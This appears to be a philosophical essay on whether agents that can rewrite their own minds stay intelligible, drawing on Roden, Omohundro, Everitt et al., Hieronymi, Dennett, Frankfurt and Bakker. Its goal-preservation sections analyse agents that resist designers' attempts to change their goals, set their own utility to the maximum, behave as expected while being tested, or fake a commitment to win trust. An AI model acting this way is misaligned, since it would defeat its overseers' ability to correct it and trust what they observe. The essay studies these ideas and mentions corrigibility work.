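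It is less clear how much foresight this would give the agent in practice. The effects of any one belief depend on many others, so the agent would have to work out how the altered state interacted with the rest of a very large system. Designers can fail at this even with a much smaller system, as they did with the chess programs of 1971. A functionalist can therefore accept that a hyperplastic agent would often be surprised by the results of its edits. She would attribute the surprise to complexity, which the agent might overcome with more time or better tools, whereas Roden thinks the obstacle would remain however much the agent learned about its own structure.

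Roden rules out functionalism at the start. He says that a common argument against reduction is that psychology expresses rational or normative relations between mental states, not causal or functional ones, and he then assumes an account like Davidson's. Citing the philosopher John Bickle, he acknowledges that a reductionist could reply that some forms of reduction don't need laws linking the two theories, and that perhaps no scientific theory is a set of generalizations, in which case psychology is not unusual. But in the final paragraph of his 2015 paper, he leaves out the assumption of an account like Davidson's and concludes that if hyperplastic agents are possible, we could not understand them with the concepts we use for ourselves, which a reader who accepts functionalism has no reason to believe.

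Anti-reductionists have a reason to think that a state's causal role isn't enough to settle what someone believes. Suppose that one of Ana's states usually takes her to platform 4, where the 6:40 leaves, but takes her to platform 5 when she is tired. A full list of what the state causes includes both. We would say that she believes the train leaves from platform 4 and makes mistakes when she is tired, not that she believes the train changes platforms according to how she slept. We choose between these interpretations by asking what it would make sense for her to think, and on Davidson's view no causal description can replace that judgment. But people make such judgments in fairly regular ways, so an agent that knew what its states would cause could learn to predict how an interpreter would describe them. Since Davidson accepts rough generalizations, he has no obvious reason to deny this.

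### Designs that no one has tried

A hyperplastic agent might be unable to foresee its own mind even if strict laws connected brains with beliefs, because it might not have discovered the laws or might change faster than it could apply them. Without such laws, an agent could still foresee the results of its edits about as well as a careful surgeon foresees the results of an operation, if it edited itself rarely and in small steps, kept records and tried its edits on copies. Roden's conclusion therefore depends mainly on how fast and how widely the agent edits itself and how little it can find out beforehand, none of which his definition settles.

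The lack of strict laws matters most to an agent that wants to give itself a radically new design. Davidson allowed that for each kind of mental event there may be a physical description that fits all and only the events of that kind, since there may be only finitely many of them. But the description might be just a long, uninstructive list, and a list of past cases is no guide to a new one. Suppose the agent plans to replace its entire memory with a system unlike any that has ever existed. If it knew a strict law, it could calculate what it would believe afterward. Without one, it would have little reason to trust rough generalizations about its old memory, and here Roden's point about changing agents is correct, unless functionalists are right about belief. The agent would have to build the new system and interpret it. Doing this in a copy would only take some time, but if the agent can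 do it only in its own brain, it won't learn what it will believe until after the change, when it may no longer be able or willing to go back.

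## Would an agent that can rewrite its goals keep them?

A hyperplastic agent that edits itself chooses its edits, presumably for the sake of something, whereas a stroke can take away a person's beliefs or desires whatever she wants. If the agent wants maps, it has a reason to avoid any edit that would stop it from wanting maps, because it would then stop making them. Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper gave Roden the idea of the hyperplastic agent, concluded that almost any agent able to rewrite itself would try to keep its goals. If he was right, anyone trying to understand such an agent can rely on its goals staying stable.

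### Judging tomorrow's goals by today's

Suppose an agent values each map it makes at 1 and values nothing else. Someone offers it an edit that would make it value each song it makes at 10 and maps at 0. If it refuses, it will make 100 maps. If it accepts, it will make 95 songs and 5 maps, because it has nearly finished those maps already. By the goals it would have after the edit, accepting scores 950 and refusing scores 0. But the agent has to decide with its current goals, by which accepting scores 5 and refusing scores 100, so it refuses.

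In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that this kind of reasoning would lead almost all self-improving systems to protect their goals. He called this tendency a drive, meaning only that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a short talk on the paper, he imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. The agent would then work against everything it used to want.

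Omohundro inferred that an agent able to rewrite itself would do so carefully. Making its algorithms more efficient would benefit it for the rest of its existence, but subtly altering its goals would do harm for just as long, judged by the goals it has now. So it would want to understand itself in detail before changing anything. It would also want to make its goals explicit, even if its designers had left them implicit in a complicated algorithm, so that later versions could serve them.

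The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and he limits it to final goals, which an agent has for their own sake. Ana's wish to catch the 6:40 is not a final goal, because it is only a means of getting to her meeting and she would drop it at once if the meeting moved. Bostrom also suggests that final goals might be the best way to keep track of software agents that can copy themselves, swap memories and rebuild their personalities, since their bodies and memories could change from one day to the next.

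By the same reasoning, a hyperplastic agent has reason to keep some of the beliefs that Roden thought it could not count on keeping. The mapmaker needs to know where the coastline runs, and it would make fewer maps if an edit removed this belief. An observer who knows what the agent wants can therefore expect it to avoid such an edit if it can. She has less reason to expect it to keep beliefs that don't affect its mapmaking, such as its beliefs about opera.

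However, we can know that an agent will keep its goals without knowing what they are. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An interpreter who followed Davidson and expected to find "a lover of the good" might take a long time to think of that goal. She could still predict that the agent would try to survive and gather resources, because these help with nearly any goal. But Bostrom warns that its particular actions could still be hard to predict, since a very intelligent agent may find means that would not occur to us.

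Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. On their view, an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. Once the mapmaker gives up its goal of making maps, it no longer has a goal that it is failing to pursue. They can still accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

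Their objection matters here because we use the intentional stance to predict that an agent will do what is rational. If giving up a goal is never irrational, assuming that an agent is rational doesn't rule out that it will give up its goals. But an agent that always takes the option it expects to lead to the most maps will refuse the edit, whether or not rationality requires it to. We can predict this refusal if we know how the agent makes choices, but not every agent has to choose this way.

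### Three ways to score an edit

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and asked which agents it applies to. In their model, the agent acts and the environment responds, over and over. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to what has happened so far, and a policy, which is the rule for choosing its actions. Any action may also replace either one.

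They compared three kinds of agent, which differ in how they score an action. In the formulas below, u is the agent's present utility function and u′ is the one it will have after the action. Its present policy is π, and its next one is π′. E is the expected value given the agent's beliefs, and V is the value of the rest of the future if the policy in brackets keeps selecting actions. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. The scores are for the offer to the mapmaker and leave out γ.

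| Agent | Score of an action | If it refuses the edit | If it accepts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u′ + γV(π)] | 100 | 950 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | E[u + γV(π)] | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | E[u + γV(π′)] | 100 | 5 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent scores each part of the future by the utility function it will have at the time, so it likes the prospect of valuing songs at 10. The ignorant agent judges everything by its present utility function but ignores that an edit will change how it acts. It expects to go on making maps either way, so it has no preference between accepting and refusing. The realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but it foresees that after the edit it would spend its time on songs.

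Everitt and colleagues proved that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to give itself a utility function that awards everything the highest possible score. In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves and discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to the maximum. A hedonistic agent would type the command, and from then on it would only have to make sure that nobody changed its utility back. A realistic agent would leave the bug alone because it would foresee that its later self would no longer try to win.

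Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy a realistic agent adopts will choose actions as good, by the agent's original utility function, as those its first policy would have chosen. The agent may still edit itself, for example to compute faster, but not in a way that makes it worse at getting what it originally wanted. Bill Hibbard had already proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent that would modify itself only for a strict gain will never do so. Everitt and colleagues' result holds even if a realistic agent chooses at random between equally good options.

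An observer could rely on the realistic agent's goals for as long as the agent existed. The ignorant agent might accidentally lose its goals at any time. Once the hedonistic agent had edited itself, the observer could predict almost nothing from its desires, because an agent that gives every outcome the highest score has no reason to choose one action over another. Ascribing a desire to it would be as uninformative as ascribing one to Dennett's lectern. Everitt and colleagues thought that such an agent might care only about surviving, or might not mind being switched off.

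It can be hard to tell whether an agent has changed its goals. Omohundro described a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it may stop playing chess and increase the number directly. An observer might think that it had lost interest in chess. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström think it is better to say that the observer was wrong about its goal from the start (*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, 2020).

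A realistic agent also resists other people's attempts to change its goals. Everitt and colleagues count this as a drawback because the agent's designers may have specified those goals badly. An agent need not resist, however, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) aims to construct goals that give an agent no incentive to prevent those goals from being replaced. To predict what such an agent will want next year, we would need to know its developers' plans.

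### When it pays to want something else

Even a realistic agent will sometimes replace its goals, if it expects this to serve its current ones. Suppose a merchant can give the mapmaker enough extra paper to make 150 works instead of 100, and the mapmaker promises to write 20 songs in return. Once it had the paper, each song would use a sheet that could have been a map, so it would have no reason to keep its promise. The merchant realizes this and keeps the paper. If the mapmaker could edit itself to care about keeping this promise, and let the merchant see that it had done so, it would get the paper and make 130 maps and 20 songs. By its present goals, that outcome scores 130, compared with 100 without the extra paper.

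Threats work in a similar way. Omohundro, who credits the idea to Carl Shulman, pointed out that an agent could give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harmed it, even if retaliating would do the agent great harm. If potential attackers knew about the desire, they might leave the agent alone, and it would never have to retaliate. Without the edit, they might expect no retaliation, since revenge would do the agent no good once the damage was done.

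Miller and colleagues think three conditions account for most cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function. The agent must expect the change to produce better results by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. An agent with no rivals would have little reason to make such changes. Among many equally matched competitors, each agent might repeatedly trade away a little of what it originally wanted until they all had nearly the same goals.

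People can often earn trust without doing anything so drastic, because they have reputations to protect. A merchant who breaks her word today will find it harder to make a deal tomorrow. Miller and colleagues think reputation would help an agent less if it could change its utility function, since others would have less reason to trust it to keep caring about its reputation.

When an agent changes its goals strategically, it becomes harder to predict for someone who knows only what it used to want. But it makes these changes for a reason, and someone who also knew about the merchant's offer could predict this one. Such changes also require the agent to let others see what it now wants, which most people can't do. An agent that can fake the evidence is an exception, because it would gain even more by appearing to care about its promise and then keeping all the paper for maps.

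An agent may also have goals about its own goals. Omohundro's example is an agent that wants the utility function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible. He thought this case was obscure and that anyone was unlikely to want to design such a system. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion, which is a familiar human ambition. He also discusses people who decide to have a child, who may not particularly like children but expect to value their own child for its own sake once it arrives. Some may want to become people who care in that way, while others may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change in their values as part of it. Either way, their friends can understand why they would choose to want something new.

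An agent may also do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and is unlikely ever to affect a decision. Bostrom and Omohundro both mention this possibility, though Omohundro thought it unlikely to arise. Such a deletion would seldom mislead an observer, because the agent would remove only what it did not expect to need. But if the agent were wrong, it would face an unforeseen situation without the preference that would once have determined its choice.

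Goals may also change by accident, as when an agent makes a mistake while copying itself. An agent that stores its goals explicitly can guard against this by keeping several copies and going by the majority. If each of three copies has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about three in a million. This protects the record of the agent's goals very well, but the rest of the agent still has to read the record correctly and act on it.

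### What the agent would have to know

All of this assumes that the agent can tell what its goals are and how an edit would affect them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the second assumption and say that future work should relax it. In their model, an agent changes its goals by choosing a new utility function, and it always knows which function it is choosing. Roden's agent can change any of its cells, but he thinks nobody can know which goals a change would produce. The proof about realistic agents therefore does not answer him, because it assumes the agent has this knowledge.

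Omohundro's argument predicts which edits an agent will make from what the agent wants and what it believes the edits will do, so it is an intentional explanation. Someone who already accepted Roden's conclusion would not accept it as a way to predict a hyperplastic agent. But Omohundro concludes only that if an agent can foresee how an edit would change its goals, it will usually reject edits that would change them. Roden can accept this. He disputes that the agent can ever have such foresight, but his reasons are weak for small edits by an agent that keeps records.

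Even without foresight, the agent might protect its goals by leaving them alone. If it has followed Omohundro's advice and stored them explicitly in one place, it can adopt the rule "never change anything in this part of memory". Roden could allow this on the agent's Agenda, because the rule mentions no beliefs or desires. The agent can follow it without being able to say what the stored goals mean.

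But if Davidson is right that mental states depend on one another, keeping the record unchanged may not keep the goal unchanged. Suppose the recorded goal is to make as many maps as possible, and the agent then rebuilds the part of its mind that recognizes maps. If the new part also classifies seating plans as maps, the agent may make seating plans even though the record stays the same. Bostrom mentions a related problem in a note. An agent that changes its ontology, meaning its basic scheme for sorting what exists, may have to translate its goals into the new scheme. To check the translation, it would have to understand what the old goals meant, and an exact copy of the record would not be enough for that.

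An agent that knew it could not foresee such effects would have a reason to stop editing itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes this argument about AI systems that could increase their own capabilities. An improved version with different goals might compete with the original for resources or destroy it, so a system that cannot ensure its successor will share its goals has good reason not to create one. Salib notes that his talk of what these systems fear and want may be metaphorical, since his argument requires only that they will act as if they had such states.

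If Salib is right, Roden's claim about foresight partly undermines his conclusion about understanding. The less an agent can foresee, the more reason it has not to rewrite itself, and the easier it becomes to predict from its present beliefs and desires. It would still be hyperplastic, even if it never rewrote itself. Roden could answer that his agent has an Agenda in purely physical terms and doesn't care whether it keeps its beliefs and desires, so it has no such reason to hold back. But if anything on its Agenda functions as a final goal, the agent has the same reason to protect that goal, and Omohundro's argument applies again, with the goal described in physical terms.

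Testing the edit on a copy would help less with goals than with beliefs. If the edited copy preferred songs and knew it was being tested, it would have a reason to keep making maps until the original had adopted the edit. The original might detect this by inspecting the copy's stored goals, but only if it knew how to read them.

The amount of harm also depends on how the agent falls short of perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek et al., 2020) found that if an agent is imperfect at choosing the best option, repeated self-modification can make its behavior drift away from its original goals exponentially. Inaccurate knowledge did not have this effect. This does not necessarily count against Roden, because in the standard model the paper used, an agent's knowledge concerns how its environment will respond to its actions. Roden's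 agent might understand its environment perfectly and still not know what an edit would do to its own mind. A survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the formal results on goal preservation as conditional results for idealized agents, and leaves open what happens when systems based on language models revise themselves over many updates.

An agent that cared about its goals might also knowingly put them at risk. Suppose an upgrade would let the mapmaker produce 200 maps instead of 100, but might destroy its interest in maps, and then it would make only 5. If the chance of losing interest is q, the expected number of maps after the upgrade is 200(1 − q) + 5q, which is more than 100 as long as q is below about 0.51. So an agent that wanted only to maximize the expected number of maps would accept the upgrade even with a 50 percent chance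 of losing interest in them. An agent that wanted exactly 100 maps would have no reason to take the risk.

Now suppose that ten such upgrades are available before the agent starts work. Each one doubles the number of maps it could make but has a one in ten chance of destroying its interest in them. The chance that its interest survives all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it does, the agent will make 102,400 maps, so the expected number is more than 35,000, compared with 100 if it refuses every upgrade. Given its present goals, it should plan to take all ten. An observer who knew how much it loved maps could predict that it would accept the first upgrade and keep accepting them for as long as it still loved maps. She should also predict, with a probability of about 0.65, that it would lose that love during one of the upgrades.

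## Would a belief or desire that can be changed at will still be one?

Roden argued that a hyperplastic agent could not foresee how its edits would affect its beliefs and desires, and Omohundro argued that it would try to preserve its desires. Both assumed that the agent would have beliefs and desires. Some philosophers writing about humans have given reasons to doubt this. If nobody can adopt a real belief just because they want to have it, then perhaps the states that a hyperplastic agent gives itself are not beliefs, and an interpreter who found no beliefs among them would be correct.

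### Believing something whether or not it is true

Ana can raise her hand if someone offers her fifty dollars to do it, but if he offers her fifty dollars in June to believe that it is Christmas Day, she can only pretend. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1970) that she can't believe this at will because beliefs "aim at truth", by which he meant that to believe something is to take it to be how things are. He contrasted this with our inability to blush at will, which is just a limit of human psychology. We can easily imagine a person who blushes as readily as she waves. *Descartes and the Voluntariness of Belief* quotes Williams's remark that beliefs are "things which we, as it were, find we have".

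The philosopher Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, discusses his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who could acquire a belief at will could acquire it whether or not it was true.
2. If she knew that she had acquired a state in this way, she could not regard it as a belief, because she could not take it to show how things are.
3. So she could never know, about any belief she had, that she had acquired it at will.
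4. But anyone who can acquire beliefs at will must know that she can.
5. She could not know this if, each time she did it, she then had to believe that she hadn't.

Suppose Ana becomes able to edit herself. On Tuesday night she is too worried about the meeting to sleep, so she tries to give herself the belief that it will go well. If she remembers the edit, she knows she would have this thought however badly she had prepared, so it is unlikely to reassure her.

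She could also erase the memory of the edit. Jonathan Bennett tested Williams's argument with an imaginary community, Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves to believe something because it would be good to believe it. A Credamite always forgets having done this. He does it only with claims for which he already thought there was some evidence, and it doesn't work if forgetting would force him to rearrange many other beliefs. If somebody later tells him what he did, he either rejects the evidence that he did it or loses the belief. Hieronymi thinks this example defeats the argument as Williams stated it. The argument's last step fails because a Credamite can know that he sometimes wills himself to believe things without knowing which beliefs he acquired that way.

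A hyperplastic agent could do the same, but it would face a problem that the Credamites don't. The records it uses to foresee the results of its edits would also show which beliefs it had installed without regard to truth. It could delete those entries, but its records would then misrepresent its own structure, and it would be more likely to misjudge its next edit. It would also have to install such beliefs sparingly. If it knew that it had installed half of the beliefs whose sources it had forgotten, it would have much less reason to trust any of them.

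But Williams's argument doesn't apply to every edit. An agent might read a timetable and write the departure times straight into its memory. It could know exactly how it came to believe that the train leaves at 6:40 and still believe it, because it would have written a different time if the timetable had shown one. An agent that wanted to make accurate maps would mostly edit its beliefs about coastlines this way.

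### Making up one's mind and working on it

Hieronymi agrees with Williams that nobody could believe at will, but she thinks his argument fails. Her own explanation begins with the questions people can ask a believer. If Ana believes that the meeting will go well, her colleagues can ask what makes her think so and how it fits with her other beliefs. These questions don't apply to someone who is only imagining a good meeting.

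A fact can count in favor of a belief by bearing on whether the belief is true or on whether it would be good to have. Hieronymi imagines that your life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and that you are a terrible liar. This is an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent, but it has nothing to do with whether he did it. If it convinces you, you believe only that it would be good to believe he is innocent, whereas if you find the evidence for his innocence convincing, you already believe he is innocent.

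She uses this difference to distinguish two kinds of control over our beliefs. We exercise evaluative control when we change a belief by answering a question about the world. Someone who thinks the drive to the airport takes forty-five minutes, and then learns she must leave at rush hour, reconsiders how long it will take. Once she reaches an answer, she doesn't need to do anything else to change her belief. Managerial control is the kind we have over cars and coffee cups, which we move to suit our purposes. We can manage our beliefs too. A person who can't sleep for wondering whether her friends got home through a storm can telephone them to find out. A pill that directly produced the belief that they got home would be another way of managing her beliefs, but it would give her no evidence.

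According to Hieronymi, the Credamites are only managing their beliefs very quickly, and although acquiring a belief this way is an action, the belief itself is not. If a cook could make dinner appear just by deciding to, dinner would be easier to prepare but no more voluntary. What matters is which question the person has to answer. When someone goes out for milk, her reasons for wanting it explain why she walks to the shop, stands in line and pays. A Credamite who decides to give himself a belief has to answer only whether it would be a good one to have. If he succeeds, he then has to answer whether it is true.

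An edit, however precise, is also a way of managing one's mind. If Ana's manager asks why she thinks the meeting will go well, "I needed to sleep" explains why she made the edit, but it gives him no reason to expect a good meeting. Hyperplasticity would let her change her beliefs as easily as she moves a coffee cup, but it would not help her decide which of them are true. She could edit the abilities she uses to weigh evidence, perhaps to become better at statistics, and this would change the answers she reached later, but the edit itself would not answer any questions. More control of this kind would not make her more responsible for what she believed. In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Hieronymi (2013) calls it a confusion to base our responsibility for ourselves on the control we have over ordinary objects.

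So Ana's installed state can be a belief even though she could have installed a different one. Whether it is one depends on what she does with it afterward. If she reconsiders it when she learns that a colleague has found a mistake in her figures, it works as her other beliefs do. If she reinstalls it every time the evidence goes against it, it becomes more like an assumption she has decided to act on. An interpreter could still use it to predict what she will do, but couldn't reason her out of it.

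Hieronymi makes the same argument about intentions. A person can't form an intention to retaliate just because having it would deter an attack. But she could rig her bombs to explode on her own soil unless she launched them, which would give her a reason to launch. An agent that gave itself a desire for revenge, as Omohundro imagined, would get the same result by editing itself.

### The brother in Cleveland

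Hieronymi allows that a pill or an operation might produce a belief, but she doesn't describe what the surgeon would have to change. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, Dennett (1975) imagined a scientist who could read whatever was written in a man's brain and rewire it as finely as he liked. The scientist tries to give the man, Tom, the false belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When a friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, Tom mentions the brother in Cleveland. The friend then asks the brother's name.

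Tom may be baffled by what he has just said and take it back. Or he may say he knows neither the brother's name nor anything else about him, but still insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett held that the scientist has failed either way. If Tom takes it back, the new state disappeared as soon as he thought about it, and if he doesn't, he is only repeating a sentence.

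Dennett concluded only that nobody could implant this belief without also implanting many others that fit with it. In a footnote, he credits Joan Straumanis with pointing out that Tom might unconsciously invent the missing beliefs himself, much as an oyster forms a pearl. There was some experimental evidence for this. In Dennett's later retelling in *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, the patient explains that his brother is called Alfonso, drives a taxi and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. The surgeon would then have produced a belief along with others about a family he had never planned. Researchers who implant false facts in language models have to look out for similar side effects.

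A hyperplastic agent that stores a single new sentence in its memory might not gain a belief by doing so. Dennett remembered the sentence "Balzac was married in Berditchev" from a play by Chekhov. He would have given it as his answer if offered a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, but he did not count it among his beliefs.

The brain also can't store every belief as a separate sentence, because we have too many. Dennett thought he could list more than a thousand things he believed about salt, including that it is not green and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. He must have worked most of these out when he needed them. An agent that wanted to stop believing that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant would therefore find no stored sentence to delete. It would have to change what it believed about salt, elephants or size, and would lose many other beliefs as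 well.

Deleting a belief that does have its own place in memory can be just as difficult. Suppose Ana removes her belief that the train leaves at 6:40. She still remembers that it arrives at 8:30 and that the journey takes an hour and fifty minutes, so she will soon work out the departure time again. To lose the belief for good, she would have to lose at least one of those other beliefs too.

The way beliefs depend on one another supports Roden's worry about unforeseen effects, but it also limits how strange those effects can be. An edit that leaves the agent hopelessly inconsistent about its family leaves it with no definite belief on the subject, rather than an exotic belief that interpreters can't grasp. An edit that produces a belief has to leave enough related beliefs in place, and an interpreter following Davidson would use these to identify it. So if Dennett is right, an interpreter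 could in principle work out whatever a hyperplastic agent believes at a given moment, though the agent may believe something else by the time the interpreter has finished.

Dennett acknowledges that some theorists still reject the view that beliefs depend on one another in this way. If they are right and beliefs are separate items in the brain, a surgeon could give Tom only the belief about Cleveland. Tom would then really believe it, no matter how oddly he talked about it in the bar.

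### Choosing what to care about

Desires look easier to install, because a desire for tea doesn't have to be true. Ana could give herself one, remember doing it and still enjoy the tea. But the philosopher Frankfurt (2005) argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* that there is more to wanting something than having a desire for it. He imagines being horrified by a sudden desire to kill his beloved son. He has the desire, but he doesn't really want to kill his son, and the desire doesn't give him even a weak reason to do so. Instead, he has to decide whether to accept the desire as his own or reject it.

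Frankfurt thinks that people take responsibility for their characters by identifying with some of their attitudes, whether or not they caused those attitudes. On this view, a desire that a surgeon implanted could become Ana's own if she accepted it, and one she installed herself could come to seem alien to her.

Caring about something requires more than wanting it. Frankfurt says we may want to flick away a crumb without minding if we stopped wanting to. When we care about something, we want to keep wanting it, and we try to revive the desire if it starts to fade. A person losing interest in her work may try a holiday or a new project. A hyperplastic agent could restore the desire directly, so its ability to edit itself might help it care about things for longer than people can.

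Frankfurt's work also suggests a problem for an agent that can change everything it cares about. He writes that nothing is important to a person unless it makes a difference that she cares about. So she must already care about something before she can decide what to care about, and someone who tried to suspend all his convictions could not begin to decide. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* also attributes to him the view that we each have to discover limits to what we can care about. Without them, he thinks, our decisions would be arbitrary and our will "too empty to be autonomous".

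The narrator of Greg Egan's short story *Reasons To Be Cheerful* (1997) comes close to having such a will. When he is twelve, a brain tumor floods him with a chemical that signals happiness. The cure kills the neurons that respond to the chemical, and for eighteen years he enjoys nothing. He can either invent reasons for his sadness or disown it as something imposed on him, which is much like the choice Frankfurt describes.

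When he is thirty, surgeons fill the gaps with an artificial network that combines the connections of 4,000 dead men. They expect it to adapt to what remains of his own tastes, but after three days it stops changing. He finds every meal delicious and every face beautiful, and he rates no piece of music below 18 out of 20. He decides that his joy is meaningless because none of these pleasures is particular to him, and he asks his doctor to switch the network off. She says her team could instead adjust it, in any direction, so that some things please him more than others, and that the decision is his.

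He likes everything, so his tastes can't help him decide, but he still has other grounds for choosing. Pictures of starvation still distress him, and before the operation he wanted a job, a family and ordinary love. If he still wants these, he has a reason to prefer tastes that would leave him time to earn a living. He has no such reason to prefer Bach to Chuck Berry, so that choice may be arbitrary. But many people's musical tastes depend on what their parents happened to play, and that doesn't make their wills empty.

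An agent that can change its desires can still have the kind of limits Frankfurt wants, because there may be some desires it would never choose to change, as with the mapmaker that refused to give up maps. Frankfurt says we can't start or stop loving someone merely by choosing to, but he allows that we can sometimes arrange things to make love more or less likely. An edit would be a very reliable way to do this. A father who could end his love for his daughter with an edit, but found the idea unthinkable, would not love her less for having the ability. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* goes further and argues that we can care about things autonomously even without the kind of necessities Frankfurt describes.

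### Edits as things an agent does

An edited state may therefore be a real belief or desire, but an interpreter might still object that such states come and go without any reason she can follow. One reply is that self-editing is an action, and agents usually have reasons for their actions. Hieronymi treats bringing oneself to believe something as an ordinary intentional action. Ana's confidence on Wednesday morning would puzzle colleagues who knew only how badly she had prepared, but not someone who knew that she had edited herself because she wanted to sleep. This is still an intentional explanation, but of what she did to her own mind.

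The explanation covers only what Ana meant to do. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, Hieronymi holds that we can ask people why they did something only if we describe it in a way they had in mind. A man who pumps water to a house without knowing the water is poisoned can't tell us why he is poisoning the guests. Roden's agent can say why it cut the link between milk and its unpleasant memories. If the cut unexpectedly also removed its belief that sour milk is dangerous, the agent had no reason for that, and we would have to explain the loss by what happened in its brain. The fewer of an edit's mental effects an agent foresees, the less its reasons explain about the mind it ends up with.

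*Russell Letson Reviews The Best of Greg Egan by Greg Egan* (Letson, 2019) describes a similar case in another of Egan's stories, *Appropriate Love*. A woman goes through severe physical and emotional changes to save her husband's life, and her love for him disappears. Her love explains why she agreed to the changes but not why it ended.

When someone else edits a mind, the reasons for the change are the editor's. The scientist's wish to test his methods explains why Tom started talking about Cleveland, but Tom himself had no reason to believe he had a brother.

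Even an agent that made all its own edits, and foresaw their effects, could become hard to predict. An observer who followed every step could explain each edit by what the agent believed and wanted just before it. But an observer who knew only how the agent began might be unable to predict where a hundred edits would lead, because the agent would choose the last of them for reasons it didn't have at the start. And if an edit left the agent caring equally about everything, it would have no reason to make or refuse another.

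## Does understanding other minds depend on their staying much the same?

Ana's manager can usually tell when she has bad news, because she closes the door, stays standing and asks about his weekend. He has no idea what her brain is doing, but these signs have often come before bad news. The novelist R. Scott Bakker thinks that people understand one another by quick methods like this, and that the methods would stop working if people could redesign their minds. Unlike Roden's argument, Bakker's doesn't depend on the claim that nobody can reliably infer beliefs from brain states.

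### Reading people by cues

A heuristic is a shortcut that solves a problem using a few cues and ignores the rest. Bakker (2015), in *Anarcho-ecologies & the Problem of Transhumanism*, explained that a cue is reliable only while its connection to the system behind it stays the same, which requires the system to stay much the same. People can understand one another without looking inside anyone's brain because their brains are so similar. In an interview with Krašovec and Bauer, *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips. An interview with R. Scott Bakker*, he attributed this similarity to belonging to one species and sharing much of the same training.

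He set out the whole argument in a comment of September 2015, which *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth* reprints:

1. Heuristics work only against a stable background that their users take for granted.
2. People understand one another by heuristics.
3. So people can understand one another only against a stable background.
4. Transhumanism, the project of using technology to redesign human beings, would change that background.
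5. So transhumanism would destroy people's ability to understand one another.

Bakker connected this with Roden's hyperplastic agents. He thought the relation between cues and minds would vary endlessly among such agents, so the cues would be useless and the agents would have to think about one another purely in terms of causes.

Bakker calls a situation in which our heuristics fail like this a crash space. In a postscript to his short story *Crash Space* (2015), he defined it as one in which our "tools seem to fit the description, but cannot seem to get the job done". The story brings together a few people who have experimental technology for adjusting their own minds and someone who doesn't. Those with the technology have almost complete control over their emotions, and the story is about how badly this kind of control fits our ordinary sense of being in charge of ourselves.

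Small improvements could cause trouble too. Bakker's "Augmentation Paradox" is that the more we improve an inherited mental ability, the more we damage every other inherited ability that relied on its old form. Suppose everyone acquired a perfect memory. Friends who now get over a quarrel partly because they forget the details would need another way to forgive each other. Someone who missed a birthday could no longer say she had forgotten, and her friends would have to find another explanation.

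The argument is less clear about what has to stay stable. If Ana edits herself so that she would rather go to the sea than to her meeting, her desires have changed a great deal, but a colleague who sees her at the station with a towel can still work out where she is going, because the edit did not change how her desires show in her behavior. An edit that made her look calm whatever she felt would be much more confusing, even if it changed none of her beliefs or desires. Bakker's third step requires only that the connection between minds and cues stay stable, and many edits would not change that connection.

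Edits that do affect this connection can make people harder to read even if they have never edited themselves. Suppose 200 employees have been asked about a missed deadline, and half of them were to blame. Without editing, 80 of the 100 guilty employees look uncomfortable, and so do 10 of the 100 innocent ones. Now suppose some of the guilty employees can switch off their discomfort. These invented figures give the following results:

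| Guilty employees who can switch off discomfort | Chance that someone who looks uncomfortable is guilty | Chance that someone who looks calm is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Half | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| All | 0 | 0.53 |

Looking calm is good evidence of innocence when nobody can edit their own mind, but almost no evidence when all the guilty employees can. Innocent employees who have never edited their minds then can't clear themselves by looking relaxed. This is a reason to agree with Bakker that his argument applies most strongly to social life. But the table also shows that the cue becomes less reliable gradually. Bakker's fourth step is that transhumanism would change the background, and his fifth is that understanding would collapse. The fifth follows from the fourth only if the changes are large, common and hard to detect.

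### Guilt with a switch

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who commissioned Bakker's story for a philosophy journal, drew a different worry from it. He argued that an emotion such as guilt can regulate what people do only if it is at least partly outside their direct control. Suppose Ana is tempted to stay in bed and tell her manager the train was canceled. She knows she would feel guilty about the lie for days, and this helps get her up. If she could switch off the guilt afterward, she would lose one of her reasons not to lie.

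Turning an emotion down also weakens the motive for turning it up again. Someone in a reckless mood might lower her concern for the future for one evening. But when she has to decide the next morning whether to restore it, she cares less about the future and may see no harm in lowering it a little more.

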